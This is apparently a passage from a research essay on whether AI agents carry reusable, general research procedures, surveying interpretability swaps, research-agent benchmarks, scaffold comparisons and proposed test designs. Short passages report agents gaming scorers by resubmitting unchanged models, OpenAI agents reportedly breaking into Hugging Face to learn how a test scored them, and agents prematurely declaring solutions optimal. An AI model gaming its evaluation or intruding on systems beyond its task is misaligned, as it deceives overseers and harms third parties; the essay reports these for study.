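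The researchers could then swap one concept for another by exchanging how strongly an activation points in their two directions. Asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 8. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant", it answered 6, although neither word appeared in the question. Across 50 questions with an unstated middle step, swaps produced the answer matching the new concept 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. The method also worked on a planned rhyme. When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light", the model wrote "morning light" instead of "coming fight".

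The experiment most relevant to reuse tested whether several operations read the same representation. The researchers made one swap, such as France for China, and applied it unchanged to questions about the country's capital, language and continent. They did this for sixteen operations on countries, months, animals and number words. The model gave the answer for the new concept in 76 of 192 trials (40%), and in 101 (53%) when they doubled the strength of the swap. The swap worked best for countries and badly for number words. Most failures occurred where the original concept was only weakly present in this format.

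Many operations can thus take the same representation as input. This is good evidence that they share content, but it doesn't show that they share procedures. In a computer program, many unrelated functions can accept a country's name as input. Similarly, the components that find a country's capital may have nothing in common with those that find its language. Elhelo and colleagues found partly separate components even for a single fact when the question format changed. A common format would let a general planning pattern work on any topic, but it would also let one narrow habit use another's results. The rival view depends on this second possibility to explain how habits combine so well.

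One result comes closer to a shared procedure, because the concept in the workspace was a decision about what to do next. The model read a history of choices between A and B and whether the last outcome had made it happy or sad, then had to repeat the choice or switch. Words such as "repeat" or "switch" became active in the workspace, and swapping them reversed the choice. But the prompt had already named both strategies, so the model only had to select one.

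Models can also do some tasks without the workspace, which matters for research agents. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the workspace. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. When they suppressed the most active workspace concepts, accuracy on multi-step questions fell close to zero at the strongest setting, while multiple-choice tests and sentiment classification were hardly affected. Anthropic's summary lists fluent speech, grammar and the recall of simple facts among the abilities that don't depend on the workspace. A routine for finding missing facts might therefore pass through the workspace while it is new to the model and bypass it after enough practice, so researchers who looked only there would miss it.

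With this suppression, the models solved school mathematics problems much better when they wrote out their reasoning than when they answered directly. Gurnee and colleagues think that writing down intermediate results reduces the need to hold them internally. So an agent that plans in text may keep much of its plan outside the workspace.

They have not identified what causes a concept to enter the workspace, which is the important step for the missing-fact routine. An agent that doesn't know who Mr Hale was can act on the gap only if something in the network registers it. A format that makes the concept "unknown" available to every later process doesn't help if that concept never becomes active.

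Lindsey and colleagues found clearer evidence of a shared procedure, although a very small one. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, it uses a feature that combines a number ending in 6 with a number ending in 9 to give a result ending in 5. The same feature was active when the model predicted the end time of an astronomical observation in a table, and when it filled in the year of an article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, though neither the table nor the citation mentioned addition. The article's year is the sum of the volume number and 1959, so the answer is 1995. Replacing the feature with one for two numbers ending in 9 changed the model's answer to 1998. In such cases the model first has to recognise that it needs to add and work out which numbers to use. Lindsey and colleagues leave how it does this to future work.

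## What AI agents doing research show

Research agents have to decide which step comes next, so studying them on whole projects provides evidence that experiments with added vectors and edited plans could not. This evidence is harder to interpret because a project can fail at any of hundreds of steps, and the agent's behavior may come from either the model or its scaffold.

### Published problems with the solution removed

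Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *ResearchGym*, turned five machine-learning papers from 2025 into tasks for agents. They kept each paper's data, evaluation code and older methods used for comparison, but removed the new method. The agent had to invent a method that beat the older ones. It could search the web, but the researchers hid everything published after October 2024 and blocked 160 URLs connected with the papers. A script scored the results, so the scores didn't depend on anyone's judgment.

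The main agent used OpenAI's GPT-5 in a simple ReAct-style scaffold. It made three attempts at each task, with up to 12 hours and $10 of model use per attempt. The table gives one measure for each task, and higher is better for all of them.

| Task | Average of three runs | Best run | Best older method | Published new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning new classes without forgetting old ones | 30.8 | 80.4 | 86.8 | 88.0 |
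| Splitting materials-science text into tokens | 14.1 | 42.3 | 83.5 | 84.9 |
| Matching images with captions | 37.4 | 59.0 | 60.7 | 63.4 |
| Explaining predictions about time series | 0.329 | 0.589 | 0.448 | 0.463 |
| Reinforcement learning from generated experience | 580 | 1,407 | 3,395 | 4,102 |

The agent beat the older methods in one of its 15 runs and completed 26.5% of the benchmark's 39 subtasks on average. Its scores varied widely between runs of the same task. On the first task, the standard deviation (37.4) was larger than the average. Some runs produced no valid result and counted as zero.

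The successful run, on time series, also beat the published method, but only on average. It scored well above that method on the measure in the table but below even the older method on a second measure (0.525 against 0.573). Its solution differed from the one the researchers had removed, so the agent had not simply remembered the paper. Garikaparthi and colleagues also found this run unusually orderly. The agent kept track of its results, made changes for a reason and recovered from errors without repeating work.

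### What one success in fifteen can mean

An agent could have a general research procedure and still produce this record if it executed the procedure badly, because errors compound over a long project. If a project had 20 steps and the agent got each one right 87% of the time, it would succeed in $0.87^{20} \approx 0.06$ of its attempts, or about one in 16.

An agent without a general procedure could also succeed once in fifteen runs. Its habits might happen to suit the time-series task, giving it a one-in-three chance on each of those three runs, and be useless for the other four tasks. The probability of exactly one success is 44% in that case, compared with 38% if every run has a one-in-fifteen chance. The observed result therefore gives almost no reason to prefer either explanation.

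More runs would help, but even a long series of successes on one task would be ambiguous, because a general procedure also succeeds more often on easier problems. Failed runs are more informative because their transcripts show whether the agent started the right routine and made a mistake, or never started it.

In a follow-up experiment, Garikaparthi and colleagues gave the agent a short description of the idea behind the missing method. This should have helped a lot if the agent's main difficulty was finding good ideas. On the reinforcement-learning task, the agent wrote a plan that followed the hint, but its program never generated the experience the method needed, and it scored 71 against the published 4,102. On the first two tasks in the table, it built working versions of the idea, but they still scored below the older methods. The researchers conclude that execution held the agent back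 more than ideas did. This conclusion is tentative because the scores vary so much and they ran the hinted version only once per task.

Another failure is directly relevant to the missing-fact routine. An agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was monitoring the log file of a long training job it had started. The file stopped growing at 12:57. Over the next eight hours, the agent checked it at least six times and once wrote, "The log file timestamp is stuck at 12:57." It guessed that the computer was buffering output and kept waiting, but the job had crashed. The agent began the routine by noticing that something was wrong, but it never tested its guess about the cause.

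There is also some evidence that agents try a narrow range of methods. Garikaparthi and colleagues examined more than 20 attempts at the first task and found that all of them combined small trainable additions to the network with a penalty for changing important weights, though the agents gave their methods different names. The instructions strongly encouraged the agents to search the literature for other ideas, but they rarely did. They often settled on an approach close to the older methods already in the code. An agent can therefore have a general routine for running and improving experiments but still try only a few familiar methods.

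### Two unpublished questions

A model tested on a question from a published paper may have already read the paper. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by using questions from two papers that were not yet public. One was about the personas that language models can adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when new data no longer resemble the data that a model for tabular data is working from. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 received each question with six days to work on it, $3,000 of model use, graphics processors and web access. The researchers who wrote the two papers then reviewed what the agent wrote.

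The authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Yet the agents had done all the engineering, repairing crashing machines and running hundreds of experiments, and had produced complete manuscripts. People stepped in only to fix a fault in the scaffold, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. Before the experiment, 9 of 11 collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they could not resolve.

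| Research step | What the agents managed | Where they fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Proposing hypotheses | Ideas that resembled the authors' own early ones | Replacements became narrower as each idea failed |
| Testing them | Many working experiments | Small, hand-picked or artificial data |
| Drawing conclusions | Honest reports of negative results | A few failures treated as proof that nothing would work |
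| Using criticism | Extra checks and qualifications | No redesign of the study |
| Changing course | Repairs to individual experiments | No fresh start on the project |
| Managing resources | Regular checks on time and spending | More than half the model budget left unspent |

The agents could backtrack on a small scale. The agent working on tables checked the statistics when a replication seemed to overturn its negative finding, and it found an error. The agent working on personas ran a comparison that contradicted its main claim. In both cases the agent had a doubt, obtained evidence and acted on it, as the missing-fact routine requires.

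Neither agent did this for the project as a whole. The one working on tables tried six approaches and abandoned them all within 14 hours, with 110 hours left. It then argued that no detector of the intended kind could exist. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this inference "a huge leap". An AI reviewer that Kirgis and colleagues had built into the scaffold also told the agent in writing that the failure of six hand-designed statistics does not establish that nothing works. That reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision, and the agents responded by qualifying their claims.

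In the options framework, the initiation set for the agents' backtracking (the situations that could trigger it) included a broken program or a surprising number, but apparently not an unpromising project. This fits mattmacdermott's picture of habits with limited triggers. It doesn't refute Gillen, because his claim is about an AI that succeeds at novel research. He would expect an agent without robust planning patterns to fail, and these agents did fail. They would be a counterexample only if they had produced good research while unable to reconsider a project.

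There are other possible explanations for why the agent did not start afresh. The instructions required a paper and did not let the agent report that it had nothing worth publishing, which may have encouraged a negative result. Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether the problem was a lack of creativity, poor judgement or fixation on an early belief. The study covered only two questions, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some core team members were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit.

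To check the effect of the scaffold, the researchers also gave the question about tables to GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's scaffold for programming agents. This agent found suitable real data, which the first agent had mostly done without, but otherwise failed in much the same ways. It spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and had little left when it chose one to test at a larger scale. The two agents had similar trouble despite using different models and scaffolds, but the models were trained on a lot of similar text and may share habits for that reason.

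### Research with a score to improve

Claude Opus 4.8, the model that failed on the two unpublished questions, did much better when given problems with a numerical measure of success. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents using this model to find ways of training small language models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as flattering users, inventing facts and obeying instructions hidden in a document.

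For each problem, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read a survey of earlier work and a shared leaderboard, proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any results. A monitor checked its code. The agent then trained the model for about half an hour, and a separate program scored it on three to five tests. Each test measured how much of the gap to a perfect score the method had closed:

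$$\text{fraction closed} = \frac{\text{new score} - \text{original score}}{1 - \text{original score}}.$$

A rise from 0.6 to 0.8, for example, closes half the gap to 1. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these fractions, which is zero if a method fails to improve the score on even one test.

The leading methods reduced all ten behaviours, and the improvements also appeared on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. This is good evidence that the methods were not tailored to particular tests. It is not evidence of transfer in the agents themselves, because they ran the same kind of machine-learning experiment throughout.

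Chen and colleagues also compared the agents with 28 researchers experienced in AI safety, who submitted 30 ideas for seven of the problems. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because each researcher had at most eight hours and could not revise an idea after seeing how it performed. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so some of their lead is luck.

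An agent that makes many attempts can succeed even if most of them fail, provided a scorer can pick out the good ones. If each proposal independently had a 3% chance of being a real advance, 150 proposals would produce at least one with probability $1 - 0.97^{150} \approx 0.99$. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, by contrast, each agent had to produce a single paper and judge for itself which line of work deserved the remaining time.

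The score also gave the agents a reason to change course. On two of the problems, they switched from supervised fine-tuning to a method that trains on preferred and rejected answers once that method performed better. So the model behind these agents can take part in abandoning an approach when a leaderboard shows that another one is ahead. With the unpublished questions, the missing ability may have been judging which approach was better without a score.

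The agents proposed a narrow range of methods here too. On flattery, 98% of the proposed methods trained the model on its own better answers, following a well-known earlier paper. On power seeking, 95% trained it on preferences between answers. Across the ten problems, Chen and colleagues found no relation between how widely the agents explored and how much they improved. Combining familiar techniques well was enough to improve, as we would expect for problems of this sort if the rival view is right.

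Chen and colleagues limit their claim to failures that existing tests can measure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) explains why that limit matters. Much alignment research has no clear test of success and is hard for people to supervise, so an automated programme doing this work could produce convincing results with systematic errors that neither the agents nor their supervisors notice.

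Scoring also gives agents a reason to study how they are scored. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of these the agent resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier result. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a security test, apparently to learn how the test scored them. This resembles the missing-fact pattern extending beyond the assigned task, although the task already involved breaking into systems.

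The companies that build these models describe faster progress in automating research. As Kirgis and colleagues note, Anthropic has pointed to Claude's rising success rate in open-ended programming sessions, and OpenAI announced in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. Both claims are self-reported. A language model judged whether Anthropic's sessions succeeded, and OpenAI's 81-page technical description of its models doesn't mention Sol's contribution. Measures like these count finished work, so they don't show whether the model, the scaffold or a supervising engineer chose the steps.

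### Having a procedure and executing it

A scaffold can also store the procedures themselves. Lei, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Reusable Agent Subroutines from Experience*, built a system called ARISE that extracts routines from an agent's past successes and saves them as text. It works in four steps:

1. An agent attempts a set of training problems, and the system keeps only the attempts that reached the right answer.
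2. A language model gives each step in those attempts a short label, such as "verify alibi consistency".
3. The model merges similar labels and ranks the resulting categories by how often they occur.
4. For each of the most common categories, the model reads five examples and writes a named routine with instructions. A library normally holds five routines at most.

When the agent works on a new problem, it sees only each routine's name and short description. It picks one and specifies a focus, such as a particular suspect. A separate call to the language model then receives the full instructions and the problem, but none of the agent's earlier work, and returns a result. In the terms used for options, the agent still decides when a routine starts, while the separate call carries it out.

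Lei and colleagues tested the system on solving murder mysteries, working out where a character believes an object is, assigning people to tasks, applying basketball contract rules and planning a day of meetings. To separate the effect of a routine's text from the effect of how it runs, they also had the agent retrieve the same instructions and follow them itself. Running the routines as separate calls was better in all ten combinations of model and task, by an average of 11.6 percentage points for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and 15.6 for DeepSeek-V3. The DeepSeek-V3 figure is less reliable because a different provider served the model in the runs with retrieved instructions.

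The advantage might come from the extra model calls, so the researchers also ran separate calls with no useful instructions and uninformative tool names. The table shows Gemini's average accuracy on the five tasks. The agent with neither feature is the ordinary ReAct agent whose attempts supplied the routines.

| | Separate calls | No separate calls |
|---|---|---|
| With the learned instructions | 77.7% | 66.1% |
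| Without them | 64.2% | 68.2% |

Gemini did slightly worse than the ordinary agent with either feature alone, but its accuracy rose by 9.5 points with both. DeepSeek-V3 did improve when it could only read the instructions, from 38.8% to 51.8%, but it reached 67.4% when separate calls carried them out. ARISE had a less general advantage over plain written reasoning in a single response. Over three repeated runs with Gemini, it was clearly better on two of the five tasks and no better at assigning people.

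A model may therefore be given the right procedure and still fail to follow it. The experiment doesn't establish why. A possible reason is that a separate call starts without a long history and has only one thing to do, whereas an agent reading the same text must also keep track of the whole problem. Results with DeepSeek-V3 are consistent with this. When the agent could see the full instructions for every routine as well as the short descriptions, its accuracy fell on two of three tasks and did not change on the third.

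The agents in the unpublished-question study had similar trouble following procedures given to them as text. Their instructions specified how long to explore before settling on an approach, but the agent working on personas planned about 42 hours of exploration and stopped after five. So when a routine is missing from a transcript, the agent may well know it but have failed to follow it. Conversely, a scaffold's success in running a stored routine is no evidence that the network would start or complete it alone.

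The stored routines also worked in another model. Lei and colleagues gave Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite the unchanged libraries that Gemini 2.5 Flash had produced. With them, Flash-Lite's accuracy was 10.7 to 32.8 points higher than with its own ReAct agent across all five tasks. Like Voyager's saved recipes, the procedures are therefore not tied to one model's weights. However, both models come from Google, and the researchers did not compare these libraries with ones that Flash-Lite had written itself.

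This is transfer between models on the same kind of task. Each kind of task had its own library, and the test problems were new cases of that kind. Some routines might also work on other kinds of task. One of Gemini's murder-mystery routines searches the story for a specific fact and returns the relevant passages, which is close to looking up Mr Hale. But nobody tried it on the basketball rules, where Gemini had written a separate routine for finding the relevant clause.

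ARISE also depends on the agent succeeding sometimes. On a trip-planning task, the agent solved only two training problems, and the resulting library left accuracy at zero. The method makes occasional successes more frequent, so it could help an agent that already backtracks well in one project out of ten, but it would have nothing to extract from an agent that never does.

### How much the scaffold contributes

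Comparisons of whole agents rarely separate the effect of the model from the effect of the scaffold. In ResearchGym, Codex with GPT-5.2 reached 62% of the published scores on average and Claude Code with Opus 4.5 reached 24%, but the two agents differ in both model and scaffold. A fair test of the scaffold has to keep the model fixed.

Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Stateless Language Agents*, did this with GPT-5.5 and four scaffolds. Their own scaffold stores the candidate solutions and measured results itself, and always starts agents in a new conversation with a summary suited to their role. One agent, the advisor, reads evidence from all lines of work and assigns experiments. The others, called workers, each see their own assignment, current solution and most recent trial result.

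Each scaffold had three runs with equal budgets on a task to speed up a small program. All three runs of the new scaffold finished ahead of all nine runs of the others, and the new scaffold matched the best competitor's final result with 93% fewer tokens. The advisor and the workers used the same model, so the advantage could not have come from a stronger model giving advice. Most of the other tasks had only one run per scaffold, because a run can cost thousands of dollars.

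In one of the competing systems, the agents made their last improvement after 231 million tokens but went on to use a billion. They repeatedly declared their solutions optimal, and in 98% of the last 1,500 sessions they used no tools. Restarting them did not help because each one resumed the conversation in which it had decided to stop. A search using the same model with a different arrangement of memory kept improving, so this failure does not show that the model lacked a routine for reconsidering its approach.

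The benefit took time to appear. Zhang and colleagues removed the separation between workers, so that each could see more than its own line of work. This made the result worse by 5 to 11 machine cycles in runs of 100 million tokens, but by 224 in a full run of a billion. On four large programming tasks, the new scaffold was behind the best competitor after a quarter of the budget and ahead at the end. A short test could therefore miss much of what a scaffold contributes.

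These results suggest a division of labour in which the scaffold controls when the agent must choose a new direction and what evidence it sees, and the model makes the choice. The scaffold prompts for a decision at regular intervals, which provides the trigger that the agents with the unpublished questions seemed to lack. Venhoff and colleagues found something comparable inside models, where a base model could take useful reasoning steps if a second model determined when to take them.

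A fresh start is not enough to make an agent change course. The fault in the scaffold that Kirgis and colleagues used forced one of their agents to begin a new session 14 times and the other five times. Each time, the agent returned to project files that recorded its existing direction, and neither agent changed course. Both could also have started assistants that knew nothing of the failed approaches, but they seldom used assistants this way. The advisor that Zhang and colleagues describe has the further advantage that its tasks come with automatic scores.

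Tools help only if the model can use them. When Garikaparthi and colleagues let their GPT-5 agent run several experiments at once, its average result fell from 39% of the published scores to 13%. In one run it started three jobs, saw empty logs, assumed the jobs had failed, and cancelled all three after 52 minutes.

Chen and colleagues removed parts of their scaffold one at a time while the agents worked on flattery. Without the forum where agents read one another's results, the share of the gap they closed fell from 23.3% to 17.1%. Without the initial literature survey, it fell from 29.4% to 20.7%. Removing internet access made no detectable difference, but the agents still had the survey, which other agents had already compiled, so this result doesn't show that looking things up is unimportant. Each comparison used only one run per condition, and the complete system's two scores, 23.3%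 and 29.4%, give an idea of how much such runs can vary.

Scaffolds can even supply the questions. *Priced Guidance* (Wen, Ma and Liang, 2026) measured how much help a model needs to arrive at the idea behind a recent paper. The model asks multiple-choice questions and assigns a probability to each possible answer. A second model that knows the paper then picks the right answer. That answer counts as $-\log_2 p$ bits of help, where $p$ is the probability the first model gave it, so a less expected answer counts as more help. For example, if the model assigns a 30% probability to the paper being about computer vision, and it is, the answer counts as 1.74 bits.

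Across 87 papers from May to September 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 needed a median of 69.9 bits of help to produce a paper's idea. If a model needs $K$ bits on average, its chance of producing the same idea without help is at least $2^{-K}$, or about one in $10^{21}$ for 69.9 bits. This is a lower limit for one particular idea, and Wen and colleagues warn against reading it as the chance of having any good idea. The measure is useful because it separates finding an idea from carrying it out.

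Deciding what to ask is a planning pattern, and in this experiment the scaffold did part of it. It gave every model a map of deep learning with 3,035 topics to work through, and then a set of questioning strategies, such as asking for a keyword missing from the current draft. The strategies improved every model's results, so the models could evidently use the answers to these questions but weren't already asking the best questions unprompted.

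### Training agents for research

If researchers trained an agent on one kind of research and tested it on another, they could observe transfer directly. Several recent projects do train research agents, and they differ in what they hold back for testing:

- In *ML-AutoResearch* (2026), smaller models learn to imitate GPT-5 on machine-learning tasks that GPT-5 itself helped to generate. Imitation could pass on a general way of working, or just the teacher's usual moves in such tasks.
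- *SciResearcher* (2026) trains a model with 8 billion parameters to carry out scientific searches and reasoning. Before testing it on a benchmark about the literature on medical treatments, the researchers trained a separate version without that benchmark's data. This guards against memorised questions, but leaving out one benchmark is much less than leaving out a field.
- *Openhagen Worlds* (2026) uses reinforcement learning in simulated laboratories, where a model with 9 billion parameters analyses an experiment's data and commits itself to decisions that a program checks. The test consists of 30 replications and 8 comparisons of methods, none of which occurs in training.

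In *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), by contrast, agents choose data and settings over five rounds to improve a language model, and hidden benchmarks then test the improved model rather than the agent. A good result would mean that the model had learned something general, as with the held-out tests used by Chen and colleagues. It would be little evidence of whether the agent could conduct a different kind of research.

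The laboratory simulations come closest to a test of reusable routines, because the agent has to apply what it learned to experiments it has not seen. But analysing a new experiment with a familiar statistics program is near transfer, and Gillen's prediction also covers tasks as distant as the railway question.

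## How to test for reusable structure

An experiment that an agent has never seen may still resemble the ones it practised on. Test designers can reduce the resemblance by inventing the whole subject, so that nobody has written about it.

### Invented research problems

*General Reasoning in LLMs*, a sequence of Alignment Forum posts from 2024 and 2025, is about whether language models can reason in unfamiliar domains. Its pilot experiment, *Numberwang*, gave 11 models a miniature research problem based on one the psychologist Peter Wason had given people. Each model saw three lists of whole numbers that obeyed a hidden rule. In each of up to 19 rounds, it proposed hypotheses, wrote five new lists to test them, and learned which of those lists obeyed the rule. It then gave a final answer.

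The lists 3, 3, 6, 9, 9, 18; 7, 7, 14, 21; and 4, 4, 8, for example, follow the rule that each number after the first either repeats the previous one or is the sum of the previous two. They also fit the simpler hypothesis that every number is a multiple of the first. Testing 5, 5, 15 can separate the two hypotheses because only the second allows it, whereas 5, 5, 10, 15 satisfies both. The models were prompted to look for tests that could prove their hypotheses wrong, but they didn't do so consistently. When a result contradicted a hypothesis, some added a special case to it instead of giving it up.

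On average the models found 11% of the ten rules. The best, Claude 3.6 Sonnet, found four, and four models found none. In about a quarter of cases a model failed because it couldn't produce output in the required format, so the scores somewhat understate the models' reasoning. One rule was a variant of the well-known hailstone sequence in which an odd number $n$ is followed by $5n+1$ instead of $3n+1$. It was easier than the designers had expected, perhaps because the models had read so much about the original.

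To rule out help of this kind, the designers planned a larger experiment with randomly generated domains. A domain might contain objects called zorples, each with a numerical "zibblosity" that doubles when someone "splorficates" the zorple. The model requests experiments, a program returns the results, and the designers test whether the model has worked out the laws of the domain. The sequence's author says that models were capable of research in these toy domains but unreliable at it. The sequence still lists the post with the results as forthcoming, so only this summary is available. *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning* (2025) gives more reason for pessimism, because models that had to learn randomly generated languages from examples did worse than very simple programs that only match clusters of tokens.

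Invented names make the vocabulary new, but the underlying structure may still be familiar. A scientist can study zorples with the same controlled experiment that works for bacteria, and a habit as narrow as "change one thing and measure everything" might be enough. The model's prompt also describes it as a scientist who should run experiments, which cues the routine. A later test from Hugging Face is based on Eleusis, a 1950s card game in which players try to discover a secret rule. It also measures whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy. This is closer to testing whether a model notices gaps in its knowledge, because an overconfident model has no reason to look for missing facts.

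### One model, two scores

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a set of 135 small games played on a grid of coloured cells. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the controls, the rules and the goal. If a person needs $h$ actions to complete a level and the AI needs $a$, the AI's score for that level is $(h/a)^2$, capped slightly above the human level. An AI that takes ten times as many actions as a person therefore scores 1%.

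The designers also tested whether two games were different enough by checking whether a single program could solve both while being at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. If each solution took 100 lines, for instance, a joint solution of 100 lines or fewer would mean that the games were too similar. This test provides a crude measure of distance between tasks, which Gillen and mattmacdermott lacked, and it depends on structure rather than wording. However, it compares the games with one another, not with what a model has learned in training.

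When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.50%. On 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%, from different harnesses (scaffolds). In the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter harness preserved its hidden reasoning state between requests and compressed long conversations so it could keep using earlier work. The two scores also came from different reasoning-effort settings, but the gap remains when the setting is the same.

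| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort in the adapter than with maximum effort in the Standard harness.

Astra's weights were the same in every run, so any routine the network had for exploring an unknown game was present in both harnesses. A reader might conclude from the 62.7% alone that these routines often fail in unfamiliar games, or from the 99.9% alone that they hardly ever do. The scores probably differ because of memory. In the Standard harness, Astra also has to judge which discoveries to write down, and it may have to use actions to rediscover what it left out. Keeping useful notes is itself a sub-procedure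 that research depends on, so the lower score reflects skill at both exploring and recording. The higher score doesn't show that Astra has one general way of exploring, because a good memory combined with separate habits for mazes, switches and movable objects could produce the same result.

Other harnesses supply strategy as well as memory. Researchers who had seen a few of the public games built one by hand, and it raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game. On another game the model scored 0.0% with or without it. Part of the routine was in the harness, which helped only where its designers' ideas applied. Harnesses have since greatly raised other models' scores. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) credited retained reasoning and compressed context with tripling the score of GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus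 5 scored 30.2% without Nvidia's harness and, according to TNW, cleared every level with it. By November, TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported a score of 100% for Astra's successor.

When scores are this close to the maximum, records of play are more useful than totals. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* used 160 replays and reasoning traces to find out why two earlier models scored below 0.5%. Astra's replays are more informative about reuse. In a third harness, which let it run code, Astra wrote a set of tools for each game. In a maze game with guards, it began with a route finder, added programs for combat and for moving patrols, and wrote another to check its predictions against what happened. Parsers, planners and search programs recurred from game to game, though this pattern in the transcripts does not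 necessarily reflect a shared mechanism.

The games don't test the trigger for the missing-fact routine, which is recognizing that information is missing. Every game requires exploration, so an agent that always explores will do well. A test of the trigger needs some tasks with missing information and some without.

### Changing the problem on purpose

One way to test the trigger is to insert an unexpected obstacle midway through an ordinary task. Suppose the agent running the ablation study has finished half its runs when the tester swaps two label names in the test data. Accuracy falls for a reason unrelated to the training recipe. The agent should stop and find out why before it compares any more variants.

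The tester runs each task in three versions: without the obstacle, with it, and with it plus a message that mentions an unspecified change in the data. If the agent has general planning patterns, it should usually investigate without being told, so the message should help only a little. If it relies on combined habits, it should deal with familiar signals such as error messages but often miss a quiet change like this one, so the message should help a great deal. Suppose the agent succeeds 70% of the time without the obstacle, 30% with it, and 65% with the obstacle and the message. The obstacle lowers success by 40 points, and the message restores 35 of them, so most of the loss comes from failing to start the routine rather than from carrying it out badly.

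The stuck log file in ResearchGym was an accidental obstacle of this sort. A tester who adds obstacles deliberately can place them at random points and choose kinds that developers are unlikely to have trained on. The tester also has to decide in advance what counts as a good response, because an agent that stops and reports a fault it can't repair has still noticed it.

Another design keeps a problem's structure and changes its surface, as psychologists did when they presented the Tower of Hanoi as a puzzle about monsters. The ablation study could become a question about three changes to a bread recipe, in a bakery where loaves vary from day to day. The agent again needs to know the normal variation, which it can find in the bakery's records, before it can interpret a small difference. An agent with general planning patterns should do about as well as before, while one that relies on habits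 from machine learning should do worse, increasingly so as the vocabulary moves further from its training.

A drop in performance can have other causes, though. The agent may not know enough about bread, just as the model without Countdown's basic skills couldn't use what it had learned from string functions. The tester should therefore check that the agent can do each step separately in the new setting before running the disguised problem. Running a version that spells out the procedure also helps. If the agent still fails after being told to measure the variation first, the disguise has made the task harder in some other way.

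The opposite design keeps the surface and changes the structure. For example, the task might read like a standard ablation study, but the log already records how much results varied across fifty earlier runs, so running every variant five times would waste the budget. In another version, two of the changes work only in combination, so removing either one removes the whole improvement, and the usual method would credit each with all of it. An agent that has learned general planning patterns should depart from the standard study, while one that has learned a habit tied to the wording should run it anyway. OMEGA's transformative problems had this form, and training on the standard method sometimes made a model worse at them.

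An agent that looked up everything, needed or not, could notice inserted obstacles and cope with disguised problems. Only the last design, which uses tasks in which nothing is missing, would show that the agent doesn't recognise when to look. If an agent does well in all three designs, researchers still have to intervene in the network to find out whether its successes share a mechanism.

### A test that combines prediction and ablation

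Several of the methods described in earlier sections fit together into one test:

1. Choose a sub-procedure and write down its trigger, its steps and the point at which it ends.
2. Find components for it on some tasks, such as machine-learning experiments, by comparing pairs of prompts that differ only in whether a needed fact is present.
3. Take a set of unseen tasks from other domains and predict in writing which ones need the sub-procedure.
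4. Disable the components and run all the unseen tasks.
5. Run the same tasks with randomly chosen components disabled, matching them to the originals in number, type and layer.

Researchers have to predict which tasks need the routine before they ablate it. Otherwise they can see which tasks suffered and then find a reason why those tasks needed it. The best way to settle whether a task needs the routine is to build two versions of the task, one that supplies the fact the routine would otherwise provide and one that doesn't. The domains should also require different kinds of answer, so that a shared effect can't come from components that only write the answer.

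Choosing which sub-procedure to test is hard because a network may not divide its work as people do. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) gives the example of a small transformer that learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap round like hours on a clock. The network used a Fourier transform, a technique for working with waves, where people might carry digits. A routine that seems natural to the researcher might correspond to several mechanisms in the network, or to part of a larger one.

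The numbers in this example are invented. Each percentage is the share of unseen tasks that the agent completes.

| Unseen tasks | Nothing disabled | Chosen components disabled | Random components disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need the routine | 60% | 25% | 56% |
| Don't need it | 62% | 58% | 58% |

Disabling the chosen components costs 35 points on the tasks that need the routine, but 4 of those points also disappear when the components are random. On the tasks that don't need it, the two kinds of ablation do equal damage. The specific effect is the difference between the two kinds of ablation on the first group, minus the same difference on the second:

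$$(56 - 25) - (58 - 58) = 31 \text{ points}.$$

With 200 tasks in each group for each condition, the 95% margin of error on this figure is about 13 points, assuming all the runs are independent. With 50 tasks it is about 27 points, which would make the result barely distinguishable from zero. Each random run can disable a different set of components, so that the comparison doesn't depend on one unlucky choice.

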